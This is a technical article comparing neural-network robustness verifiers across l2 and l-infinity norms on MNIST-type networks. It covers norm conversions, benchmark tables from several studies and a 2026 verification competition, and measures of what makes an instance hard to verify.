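The choice of 0.01 was still reasonable, since it is within about 11% of the half-width for a flat decision boundary whose normal vector has Gaussian entries. Volume is a poor guide to robustness because a single counterexample disproves robustness, however small the region of counterexamples. A box with the same volume as the ball also barely overlaps it, because a random point in a box of half-width 0.0184 is almost always about 0.30 from the centre, outside the ball of radius 0.25.

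### Why no conversion works for every network

The flat-boundary rule depends on the weights, and real weights aren't independent Gaussian draws. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when the boundary depends on a single pixel, to √n, when it depends equally on all n pixels. For 784 pixels, the upper limit is 28. With equal weights on 100 pixels and zero on the rest, the ratio is 10, so an l2 radius of 0.25 would match a half-width of 0.025.

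We can estimate the ratio for MNIST networks from attack results. Weng and colleagues report the average size of the changes that attacks needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, over 100 test images:

| Hidden layers | l2 | l-infinity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 1.196 | 0.0806 | 14.8 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 1.226 | 0.0811 | 15.1 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 1.878 | 0.1291 | 14.5 |
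| 3 layers of 1,024 | 2.039 | 0.1484 | 13.7 |

At these ratios, an l2 radius of 0.25 would match a half-width of about 0.017 or 0.018. This is close to the volume match, but only by coincidence, since the volume formula doesn't use the network. The ratios are approximate because an attack may miss the nearest counterexample. On the two smaller networks, the average l-infinity attack distance was 4% and 19% above the exact average from Reluplex.

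Even if we knew the ratio for the decision boundary exactly, the two questions could differ in difficulty. An exact verifier also has to deal with the boundaries where neurons switch on or off, and each of these has its own ratio. The small network shows the effect:

| Boundary | l2 distance | l-infinity distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 switches | 0.354 | 0.25 | 1.414 |
| h2 switches | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
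| Label changes | 0.791 | 0.625 | 1.265 |

An l2 radius of 0.7 and an l-infinity radius of 0.553 are each 89% of the distance to the change of label in their own norm, so the network is robust in both cases by the same relative margin. But the l2 disc reaches only h1's line, while the l-infinity square reaches both h1's and h2's. In l2, FGP would search two regions and return "robust". In l-infinity, it would reach the region where h1 is on and h2 is off, find an inconclusive decision line at a distance of 0.375, and return "unknown".

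Dividing 0.7 by 1.414 instead gives a square with a half-width of 0.495. Like the disc, this square reaches only h1's line, but it covers only 79% of the distance to the change of label. No single half-width matches both the neuron boundaries and the decision boundary. A 60-neuron MNIST network has many more boundaries to match, and their ratios can differ from one image to the next.

Training can also shift the ratios. Fromherz and colleagues used adversarial training with l2 perturbations for the MNIST networks in both of their tests. Training against l-infinity perturbations penalises large values of ‖w‖₁ more directly, which could produce networks with a different ratio between the two distances.

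### The effect of limiting pixels to between 0 and 1

Most of an MNIST image is black, so limiting pixels to valid values removes much of both the ball and the box. Even so, two of the three conversions hardly change.

Every pixel can still move by 0.01 in at least one direction, so the farthest corner of the box is no closer than before, and the smallest l2 ball containing a box of half-width 0.01 still has radius 0.28. The volumes also still match, because each black pixel removes exactly half of both shapes. Nearly black pixels make a slight difference.

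The flat-boundary match changes more. A black pixel can't get darker, so it can't contribute if moving towards the boundary requires that. Suppose 600 of the 784 pixels are black and half of those would have to get darker. That leaves 484 usable pixels, and the Gaussian ratio falls from 22.3 to √(2 × 484/π), or about 17.5. The half-width that matches an l2 radius of 0.25 rises from 0.011 to 0.014. It rises because the limit on pixel values moves the boundary farther away by a larger factor in l-infinity (about 1.6) than in l2 (about 1.3).

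Tools also enforce the limit on pixel values differently. Jordan and colleagues restrict GeoCert's search to valid images, and Tjeng and colleagues put the limit into MIPVerify's constraints. FGP searches the whole ball and applies the limit only when it checks a possible counterexample. If an image is robust over valid pixel values but has a counterexample with a negative pixel, a complete verifier that enforces the limit can prove the image robust, but FGP can only return "unknown" or time out. A comparison should therefore state the limit as part of the instance, even when all tools use the same norm.

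### The same verifiers in l-infinity

Fromherz and colleagues tested FGP, GeoCert and ERAN (in its complete mode) in l-infinity at a half-width of 0.01, with 100 images per network and the same 120-second limit. Each cell gives the median runtime in seconds, then the number of robust / not robust / unknown / timeout results.

| Network | FGP | ERAN | GeoCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | 0.004; 94 / 0 / 6 / 0 | 0.017; 95 / 5 / 0 / 0 | 0.360; 95 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
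| mnist20x6 | 0.016; 95 / 0 / 4 / 1 | 0.054; 97 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 0.988; 97 / 3 / 0 / 0 |
| mnist20x9 | 0.021; 84 / 4 / 8 / 4 | 0.080; 92 / 8 / 0 / 0 | 2.799; 89 / 8 / 0 / 3 |
| mnist40x3 | 0.094; 91 / 2 / 5 / 2 | 0.040; 96 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 2.843; 94 / 4 / 0 / 2 |
| fmnist100x6* | 0.012; 85 / 7 / 8 / 0 | 0.982; 91 / 9 / 0 / 0 | 0.750; 91 / 9 / 0 / 0 |
| fmnist100x10* | 0.021; 92 / 1 / 7 / 0 | 2.104; 94 / 6 / 0 / 0 | 1.308; 93 / 6 / 0 / 1 |

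FGP has the lowest median on five of the six networks, but it decides the fewest images on all six. Of the 600 runs, ERAN decided all, GeoCert 594 and FGP 555. FGP found only 14 of the 35 counterexamples that ERAN found, probably because it tests only one of a plane's nearest points.

Changing the norm changes whether FGP or GeoCert decides more images. On the four MNIST networks, FGP decided 303 of 400 images in the l2 test and GeoCert decided 196. In the l-infinity test, GeoCert decided 395 and FGP decided 370.

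The l-infinity test was also easier, so much of GeoCert's improvement could come from having less to search rather than from the norm. ERAN found 20 non-robust images across the four MNIST networks, while the l2 tests had found at least 45, apparently among the same test images.

The medians help to separate the two effects:

| Network | FGP, l2 | FGP, l-infinity | GeoCert, l2 | GeoCert, l-infinity |
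|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 10.99 | 0.360 |
| mnist20x6 | 0.174 | 0.016 | 78.93 | 0.988 |
| mnist20x9 | 7.389 | 0.021 | over 120 | 2.799 |
| mnist40x3 | 6.712 | 0.094 | over 120 | 2.843 |

FGP computes the distance to a plane with a short formula in either norm, so the choice of norm should barely affect the time it spends per region. Its median runtime still fell by a factor of 3 on mnist20x3 and about 350 on mnist20x9, most likely because it searched fewer regions.

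GeoCert's median time fell by a factor of about 31 on mnist20x3 and 80 on mnist20x6, while FGP's fell by factors of 3 and 11. GeoCert's additional speedup, a factor of seven to ten, probably comes in part from solving linear programs instead of quadratic ones. This estimate is rough because FGP's fixed overhead may have kept its shortest times from falling further.

### How much slower are solvers in l2?

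A cleaner test keeps the network and the task fixed and changes only the norm. Weng and colleagues did this for two methods that compute a certified lower bound on the distance to a counterexample. Their own method, Fast-Lin, uses the formula for linear functions given earlier, and the other calls an optimisation solver.

| MNIST network | Method | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 1,024 | Fast-Lin | 0.156 s | 0.128 s |
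| 2 layers of 1,024 | Solver | 20.8 s | 195 s |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | Fast-Lin | 1.12 s | 0.906 s |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | Solver | 52.7 s | 714 s |

The solver took 9 to 14 times as long in l2 as in l-infinity, while Fast-Lin took slightly less time. On the first network, Fast-Lin was therefore about 130 times as fast as the solver in l-infinity and about 1,500 times as fast in l2. Both methods are incomplete, so these figures don't apply directly to exact verifiers, but they show that the speed ratio between two methods can differ by a factor of ten between norms.

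The solver's extra time also improved the certified radius more in l2 than in l-infinity. On the network with two layers of 20 neurons, the tightest solver-based method proved an average l-infinity radius of 0.0319, 3% more than Fast-Lin's 0.0309. In l2 it proved 0.918, 46% more than Fast-Lin's 0.628. Fast-Lin therefore looks like a much better substitute for the solver in l-infinity than in l2.

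The contrast for MIPVerify is larger but harder to interpret. Tjeng and colleagues used it to compute the exact adversarial error of an MNIST network with two layers of 200 neurons, for l-infinity perturbations of radius 0.1, in an average of 3.69 seconds per image. In the l2 tests by Fromherz and colleagues, MIPVerify decided no images on six of the seven networks, including mnist40x3, which has only 120 neurons.

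Neither the radius nor the number of neurons explains why the l-infinity question was easier. A half-width of 0.1 corresponds to an l2 radius of at least 1.36 by all three conversions, more than five times the 0.25 used in the l2 tests. The network that was verified faster had 400 neurons.

Differences in training might affect the comparison. Tjeng and colleagues penalized first-layer weights when they trained the larger network, and on average only 55 of its 400 neurons were unstable. No comparable count is available for mnist40x3.

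The way MIPVerify handles l2 could also have slowed it down. Tjeng and colleagues describe l2 as a distance to minimise, not as a limit on the input. If a run searches for the nearest counterexample without first restricting the input to a small region, it has to compute each neuron's bounds over all valid images. Doing this made their l-infinity runs much slower too.

The MIPVerify results are good evidence that strong performance in the l-infinity norm doesn't guarantee strong performance in l2. They don't show how much of the slowdown the norm caused. Measuring that would require runs in both norms on the same networks, with the same restriction on the input.

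### A cross-norm comparison from 2026

Researchers still compare tools across norms, because the tool they want to compare with may not support the norm they use. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) compares an l2 certifier with GPUPoly, the part of ERAN that runs on a graphics card and supports l-infinity. The test sets include MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two versions of EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters.

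Murray's certifier accepts an image if its margin is greater than L × ε plus an allowance for rounding errors in the network, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. GPUPoly encloses each neuron's output between linear bounds. Neither tool is complete, because both can fail to certify an image that has no counterexample.

Murray chose GPUPoly's l-infinity radius by dividing the l2 radius by the square root of the number of inputs and rounding down, so the l-infinity box lies inside the l2 ball. The table gives each tool's verified robust accuracy as a percentage. The "exact" columns ignore rounding in the network, and the "32-bit" columns allow for it.

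| Test set | l2 radius | Box half-width | l2 certifier, exact | GPUPoly, exact | l2 certifier, 32-bit | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0107 | 95.40 | 97.09 | 95.31 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.0089 | 79.54 | 49.43 | 79.08 | 17.49 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 0.0107 | 75.37 | 74.46 | 75.01 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 0.0107 | 71.25 | 54.54 | 70.06 | 0.69 |

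The box lies inside the ball, so every image that the l2 certifier proves robust is also robust over GPUPoly's box. On Fashion-MNIST, the l2 certifier therefore proves GPUPoly's l-infinity property for at least 79.54% of images, while GPUPoly proves it for 49.43%. This comparison requires no assumption about how the radii correspond.

The same reasoning doesn't work in the other direction. On MNIST, GPUPoly certifies 1.69 percentage points more images, but the property it had to prove was easier. Some of the additional images may be robust over the box but not over the ball, so no sound l2 tool could have certified them. The l2 certifier may also have missed some robust images because its Lipschitz constant was too large. A complete verifier could separate these explanations by testing the additional images in both norms.

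The networks give the l2 certifier an advantage because they were trained with a method designed for certification with Lipschitz constants in l2. The results therefore don't show how the two tools would compare on networks with ordinary adversarial training. Murray plans an l-infinity version of the certifier, which would allow a comparison in a single norm.

The 32-bit columns also reflect a difference unrelated to norms. GPUPoly's allowance for rounding errors grows through the network much faster than the l2 certifier's. This removes nearly all of GPUPoly's certificates on the 47-class test set, even though Murray used a modified version that undercounts some rounding errors in GPUPoly's favour. In its standard 32-bit configuration, GPUPoly certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other three test sets.

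The runtimes depend less on the radius, because both tools do roughly the same computation at any radius. On MNIST, the l2 certifier took 2 to 5 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, after 5.5 seconds of preparation for the network. The modified GPUPoly took 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

### Designs for a fair comparison

The simplest fair design gives every tool the same ball in the same norm, so that differences in the results come from the tools and their settings. But this excludes any tool that does not support the chosen norm, and the choice can determine which tool ranks first. FGP would decide the most images in the l2 test at 0.25 and the fewest in the l-infinity test at 0.01.

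Running each tool in every norm it supports avoids that choice. The results should stay in separate tables, since an average over norms would hide reversals like the one between FGP and GeoCert. This approach doesn't help with tools that support only one norm, and the results in each table still depend on the radius used. Testing several radii in each norm would show whether a tool leads at all of them or only at one, but it would require many more runs.

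A third design adjusts the radii until verification is about equally hard in both norms, for example until a reference verifier decides the same share of images in each. The reference is hard to choose because different verifiers can give different matching radii. On mnist20x3, FGP decided 95 images in l2 at 0.25 and 94 in l-infinity at 0.01, so these radii already match by its results. GeoCert decided 91 and 100 at the same radii, so matching its results would require a larger l-infinity radius, at which FGP would probably decide fewer than 94.

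Matching the true share of robust images across the two norms would remove this dependence on a reference tool. For mnist20x3, at least 9 of the 100 images were not robust in the l2 test, compared with exactly 5 in the l-infinity test, so the half-width would have to be larger than 0.01. But finding the right half-width requires exact results in both norms, which are often unavailable. Attacks could provide an estimate, though an attack may be stronger in one norm than in the other. Even if the shares were equal, one norm might produce more unstable neurons.

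Containment needs no assumption about difficulty. For MNIST, robustness at an l2 radius of 0.28 implies robustness at an l-infinity radius of 0.01. This makes it possible to check tools with no norm in common against each other:

| Verdict in l2 at 0.28 | Verdict in l-infinity at 0.01 | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Yes |
| Robust | Not robust | No |
| Not robust | Robust | Yes |
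| Not robust | Not robust | Yes |

The result in the second row would mean that one of the tools has an error, provided both use the same reference label and pixel limits. Fromherz and colleagues' published l2 and l-infinity results can't be checked this way, because a box of half-width 0.01 extends beyond their l2 ball of radius 0.25. A half-width of 0.0089, or an l2 radius of 0.28, would have made the check possible with almost no extra effort.

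Individual counterexamples allow a more precise test, because we can measure the same change in both norms. Suppose an l-infinity tool finds a counterexample in which 400 pixels change by 0.01 each. The change has an l2 length of 0.01 × √400 = 0.2, so the counterexample also disproves robustness at an l2 radius of 0.25, even though the whole l-infinity box doesn't fit inside that l2 ball.

Containment can rank tools in only one direction. If the l2 tool certifies more images, as on Murray's Fashion-MNIST network, it has done better on a harder problem, but if the l-infinity tool certifies more, the result is inconclusive. Reversing the containment would require a box that holds the whole l2 ball, with a half-width of 0.25 for an l2 radius of 0.25. That is about three times the average change that the l-infinity attack needed on Weng and colleagues' small MNIST networks, so an l-infinity tool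 would have very few robust images to certify on networks like these.

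## Which exact verifiers do best on MNIST-type networks?

No verifier leads every comparison on MNIST. In the 2026 competition, alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, using a graphics card, decided the most instances on the benchmarks that involve MNIST. PyRAT came first in a 2026 test that used only a CPU. The large comparisons all limit each input value separately, so they don't mix norms. But they use different networks, hardware and settings, any of which can change the ranking.

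### Forty-one MNIST networks and eight verifiers

In a 2024 study, König and colleagues collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers. They tested 100 images on each network at nine l-infinity radii from 0.004 to 0.04, focusing on 0.012. The runs took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

Each of the eight complete verifiers had either finished in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition or worked with DNNV, which translates one input format for many tools. The comparison leaves out MIPVerify because DNNV could not run it on robustness instances, and Reluplex because Marabou had replaced it. Each CPU run was limited to one Intel Xeon core, 3 GB of memory and one hour. Each GPU run had one hour on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, with no memory limit.

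Of the 41 MNIST networks, 25 use only ReLU activations, which gives 2,500 instances at radius 0.012. The table shows how the five CPU-based tools performed on these instances.

| Tool | Decided | Timeout | Out of memory | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 697 | 4 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 0 | 746 | 0 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 906 | 593 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 452 | 177 | 1,000 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 1,757 | 200 | 185 |

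The tools failed for different reasons. Neurify accepts only images stored in certain formats, which explains most of its 1,000 errors. It decided 58% of the other 1,500 instances. All of nnenum's failures came from the memory limit, but when König and colleagues gave it more memory, it mostly timed out instead.

The verifiers that run on graphics cards decided more instances. Beta-CROWN, which later became part of alpha,beta-CROWN, decided 2,247 of the 2,500. MN-BaB, which bounds groups of neurons together, decided 2,103, and BaDNB, another branch-and-bound verifier, decided 1,188.

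This order mostly reflects which networks each program could handle. BaDNB's 1,312 failures were all errors, many of them from unsupported network structures. Errors also account for 301 of MN-BaB's 397 failures and 251 of beta-CROWN's 253, so beta-CROWN decided all but two of the instances it could run. With an hour per instance at this radius, the search itself rarely caused a failure.

The graphics-card tools did worse on non-robust instances. Together, they found counterexamples for 128 of the MNIST instances, while the processor-based tools found them for 169. At least 41 non-robust instances therefore got no correct verdict from any graphics-card tool, perhaps because of the same errors.

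### What each tool adds to the others

A count of decided instances doesn't show whether two tools decide the same ones. König and colleagues therefore also measured what each tool adds to a portfolio, a set of tools that run on the same instance until one of them decides it. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V decides, the marginal contribution of a tool v is

s(V) − s(V without v).

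This is the number of instances that only v decides. The Shapley value instead averages v's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the portfolio. For a count like s(V), this divides the credit for each instance equally among the tools that decide it.

The graphics-card results show how different the two measures can be. The published totals and shares are enough to work out which tools decided the same MNIST instances:

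| Decided by | Instances |
|---|---|
| All three tools | 948 |
| Beta-CROWN and MN-BaB | 1,102 |
| Beta-CROWN and BaDNB | 197 |
| MN-BaB and BaDNB | 35 |
| MN-BaB alone | 18 |
| BaDNB alone | 8 |
| Beta-CROWN alone | 0 |

Beta-CROWN decided the most instances, but its marginal contribution is zero because at least one of the other two tools also decided each of them. Its Shapley value is 948/3 + (1,102 + 197)/2 = 965.5, or 42% of the total. MN-BaB's share is 39% and BaDNB's is 19%. Beta-CROWN is the best choice for someone using only one of these tools, but it would add no verdicts for someone already running the other two.

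König and colleagues conclude that no single verifier is best and that the leading tools complement each other. Among the GPU tools on MNIST, this complementarity comes mainly from differences in software support. The other two tools decided 61 instances that beta-CROWN missed, and beta-CROWN returned an error on at least 59 of them.

The CPU-based tools differ more in how they search. VeriNet failed to decide 114 instances that another tool decided, almost all because it ran out of time. BaBSB decided only a fifth as many instances as VeriNet but had a larger marginal contribution. Together, the five tools decided 1,913 instances, and only 42 of these were decided by every tool.

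Running several tools takes more processor time unless they share a single time limit. When König and colleagues gave VeriNet and nnenum half an hour each, the pair decided 1,817 MNIST instances, only 18 more than VeriNet alone in an hour. All five tools together decided 1,913, but with up to five hours of processor time per instance. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet decided 963 instances with half an hour each, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

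Which tool is useful also depends on the radius. Marabou was well behind most of the other CPU-based tools at small radii but matched or passed them at large ones. Over all nine radii, it accounted for 44% of the total marginal contribution on MNIST, the highest share of the five tools.

To compare CPU and GPU tools at equal cost, König and colleagues used cloud prices to cut the GPU tools' time limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds. Beta-CROWN and MN-BaB were still the most cost-efficient in many cases. But Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of any tool over all nine radii on MNIST, so a cheap CPU run could still decide instances that the GPU tools did not.

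### PyRAT leads on a processor

More recently, Troxell and colleagues tested five current tools on their own robust-by-construction instances and on two older competition benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21. MNIST_fc has 90 instances on fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, and oval21 has 30 instances on convolutional networks. Every tool ran on a server with 32 Intel Xeon cores and no graphics card, with a limit of 360 seconds per instance. The mean times count each timeout as 360 seconds.

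| Tool | MNIST_fc: decided | MNIST_fc: mean time | oval21: decided | oval21: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 47 of 90 | 162.7 s | 8 of 30 | 283.9 s |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 41 | 224.8 s | 15 | 237.1 s |
| Marabou | 38 | 211.5 s | 20 | 110.6 s |
| nnenum | 37 | 209.1 s | 3 | 328.9 s |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 266.8 s | 18 | 160.9 s |

PyRAT leads on MNIST_fc by only six instances, and the runs covered few random seeds, so the top two could swap places if the runs were repeated. Second and fifth place are also only six instances apart. It is safer to conclude that all five tools left about half or more of the benchmark undecided.

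More time would not necessarily resolve the undecided runs. If all 43 of PyRAT's had timed out, its mean time would have been at least 172 seconds. Its actual mean is lower, so some of those runs must have ended in another way, such as an error or an "unknown". The same is true of nnenum.

The order on oval21 is almost the reverse. PyRAT falls from first to fourth, while Marabou and NeuralSAT take the top two places. Both benchmarks used the same machine and time limit, so the difference in order must come from the instances.

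### MNIST in the 2026 competition

The competition described by Ladner and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks. Its regular track has 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. Alpha,beta-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points, Vibecheck second with 2,278.6, PyRAT third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. The top three were the same in the extended track. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

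None of the 24 benchmarks consists only of ordinary MNIST classifiers, but three include MNIST in some form:

- CORA has nine networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. They cover three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number images of SVHN) and three training methods. Each of the 180 instances has a 30-second limit.
- The distribution-shift benchmark joins an MNIST classifier to a network that generates slanted versions of a digit. The 72 instances ask whether the label holds for a range of slants, so the ball is in the generator's hidden space and not in pixel space.
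- ReluSplitter takes instances from four older benchmarks, including MNIST_fc and oval21, and rewrites the networks to make them harder to verify. It has 120 instances.

The table gives the number of instances each tool decided. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Tool | CORA (180) | Distribution shift (72) | ReluSplitter (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 152 | 72 | 120 |
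| Vibecheck | 152 | 72 | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | 151 | 72 | 108 |
| PyRAT | 150 | 72 | 94 |
| Bright | 149 | – | 82 |
| SuperSimple | 147 | 61 | 52 |
| n2v | 145 | 72 | 33 |
| CORA | 140 | 72 | – |
| NNV | 104 | 57 | 57 |
| nnenum | 22 | – | – |
| ACT | 6 | 65 | 108 |

The leading tools perform almost equally well on the first two benchmarks. Six tools decided every distribution-shift instance, and the top four on CORA are within two instances of each other. Even SuperSimple is only five instances behind the leaders there.

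ReluSplitter distinguishes between the tools better, but alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck decided every instance. Alpha,beta-CROWN decided only 41 of 90 instances on MNIST_fc, but ReluSplitter uses only selected instances from the older benchmarks. Its developers set the time limits from earlier competition results, so they probably favoured instances that some tool had already decided.

### Why the two rankings differ

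Alpha,beta-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT all ran on a graphics card in the competition but not in the tests by Troxell and colleagues. Alpha,beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT may have lost more performance than PyRAT did, since alpha,beta-CROWN in particular relies on bounding many branches at once. Running each verifier on the same instances with and without the card would measure the effect.

nnenum's eleventh place in the competition is weak evidence of how well it handles small fully connected networks. It has results on only 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and each missing benchmark scores zero. On the collision-avoidance networks, it decided 183 of 186 instances, close to the leaders. Hardware can't explain its rank, because its team chose a machine without a graphics card.

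Wrong answers also affected the ranking. NeuralSAT decided 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances, but 86 incorrect results reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86, it would have gained about 89 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT. On the three benchmarks that involve MNIST, NeuralSAT scored 289 points and PyRAT 277. PyRAT therefore placed third because of its results on other tasks and NeuralSAT's penalties.

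Marabou did not enter the competition, and Troxell and colleagues did not test Vibecheck, so no result here shows how the two tools compare or how Vibecheck would do without a graphics card. The competition teams had also tuned their tools for benchmarks they had seen in advance, and the two comparisons may have used different versions of the same program.

For fully connected MNIST networks, the evidence best supports using alpha,beta-CROWN or Vibecheck if a graphics card is available. On a processor alone, PyRAT is a reasonable first choice, but its lead is small, so it would be sensible to try alpha,beta-CROWN or Marabou on the instances it leaves undecided.

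### Gains from newer methods

Most of the recent papers on MNIST test an improvement to one verifier instead of ranking several. Davis and Wu, for instance, showed that their lemmas help Marabou prove more MNIST instances robust. Their results don't show whether the improved Marabou would beat PyRAT, because PyRAT ran on different instances.

Liao and colleagues designed their partial integer program for the images that alpha,beta-CROWN leaves undecided. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* instead bounds several neurons together in Marabou, which should help where separate bounds allow combinations of neuron values that no input can produce.

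These tests are small. The multi-neuron paper uses only 100 MNIST test images, so a gain of a few images could disappear on a different set of 100.

Testing more images on the same network only partly solves the problem, because the network's training and shape affect every result. The 2,500 MNIST instances in the 2024 study come from only 25 networks, so a tool that can't read one network's file loses 100 instances. A new method that works well on two or three MNIST networks may be exploiting a property those networks share.

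### What makes an MNIST instance hard?

Troxell and colleagues propose five measures of difficulty that don't depend on any particular verifier:

- the smallest margin found by sampling points in the ball;
- the interval gap, which is the distance from that margin down to the interval-arithmetic bound, divided by the size of the margin;
- the share of neurons that are unstable according to interval arithmetic;
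- the number of different linear behaviours found in the ball, on a logarithmic scale;
- the spread of the margin's gradient over the input values.

The small network shows how quickly the first four can change with the l-infinity radius:

| Measure | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Interval gap | 2 | 10 |
| Unstable neurons | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Linear pieces in the ball | 2 | 3 |

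For the last measure, let g be the gradient of the margin at a sampled point. The spread is the average of

‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂²

over the samples. It is 1 if the margin depends on a single pixel and 784 if it depends equally on every pixel of an MNIST image. With both neurons on, the small network's margin is 2.5 − x1 − 3x2, so the spread is 4²/10 = 1.6. This is the square of the ratio that determines how l2 and l-infinity radii correspond for a flat boundary. Weng and colleagues' attack distances gave ratios of about 14 to 15 for small MNIST networks, which suggests a spread of roughly 200 pixels.

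Unstable neurons are the traditional explanation for difficulty, and ReluSplitter tests it directly by changing the neurons without changing what the network computes. A simple way to do this is to replace a neuron that is always on with two that are not. At an l-infinity radius of 0.2 in the small network, z2 stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so h2 is always on. Within the ball, h2 therefore equals

1 + ReLU(z2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − z2).

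Both new ReLUs switch at z2 = 1, inside the ball. The output is the same for every input in the ball, but a verifier that encloses each ReLU between straight lines no longer gets an exact bound. The best lower line for h2 is now 0.2 too low. The margin is large enough to allow for this error here, but hundreds of such errors in a larger network could force the verifier to split.

The number of unstable neurons is still an incomplete guide to timeouts, since it hardly affects them when the gradient is concentrated on a few input values. Troxell and colleagues also found that loose bounds can make verification hard even when local behaviour is simple. In instances that are safe because every corner of the ball is safe, they found only one linear behaviour and almost no gradient by sampling, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew.

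Troxell and colleagues also considered the numbers of parameters, layers and neurons, but left them out of their final five measures. They note that counting parameters can't tell you whether a network is large but easy or small but hard. The five measures are more informative, but they are computed from sampling and simple interval bounds, and they are only correlated with timeouts. A verifier with better bounds could solve an instance easily even if its interval gap is large.

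### From MNIST to larger images

In the 2024 study, 91% of the MNIST instances that a processor-based tool decided were robust, but at the same radius 97% of those decided on CIFAR-10 were not. The MNIST ranking therefore mostly measures how well a tool proves robustness, while the CIFAR-10 ranking mostly measures how well it finds counterexamples. A tool could rank first on one dataset and do badly on the other even if image size made no difference.

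Larger networks also cause more technical failures. On ReLU networks, nnenum decided 1,754 instances on MNIST but 76 on CIFAR-10, where it ran out of memory 1,024 times and returned other errors 1,400 times. Beta-CROWN led the GPU tools on MNIST, but BaDNB led on CIFAR-10 with 2,332 instances to beta-CROWN's 1,828.

The table shows the share of instances that each tool decided in the more recent 2026 competition. The CORA benchmark uses small images, while the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use larger networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers.

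| Tool | CORA | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 84.4% | 80.0% | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | 84.4% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 83.9% | 68.5% | 68.0% |
| PyRAT | 83.3% | 59.5% | 55.0% |
| SuperSimple | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| n2v | 80.6% | 16.0% | 17.5% |

The top four verifiers on CORA rank in almost the same order on the two larger benchmarks, but the gaps between them change. PyRAT is one percentage point behind the leaders on CORA and more than 30 behind on TinyImageNet. Some of this difference comes from how the benchmarks were built rather than from image size, because the alpha,beta-CROWN team, which proposed the two larger benchmarks, removed instances that simple linear bounds could prove.

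Larger images also allow the gradient to spread over more input values. On oval21, seven consecutive instances had a spread above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. At most two of the five verifiers decided each of these instances. An MNIST image can't reproduce this difficulty, because its spread can't exceed 784.

A large network can be easy to verify if the property being checked is simple. Alpha,beta-CROWN decided all 18 competition instances on the image network with 138 million parameters, some of which allow only one pixel to change. It decided fewer than half of the MNIST_fc instances when run without a graphics card.
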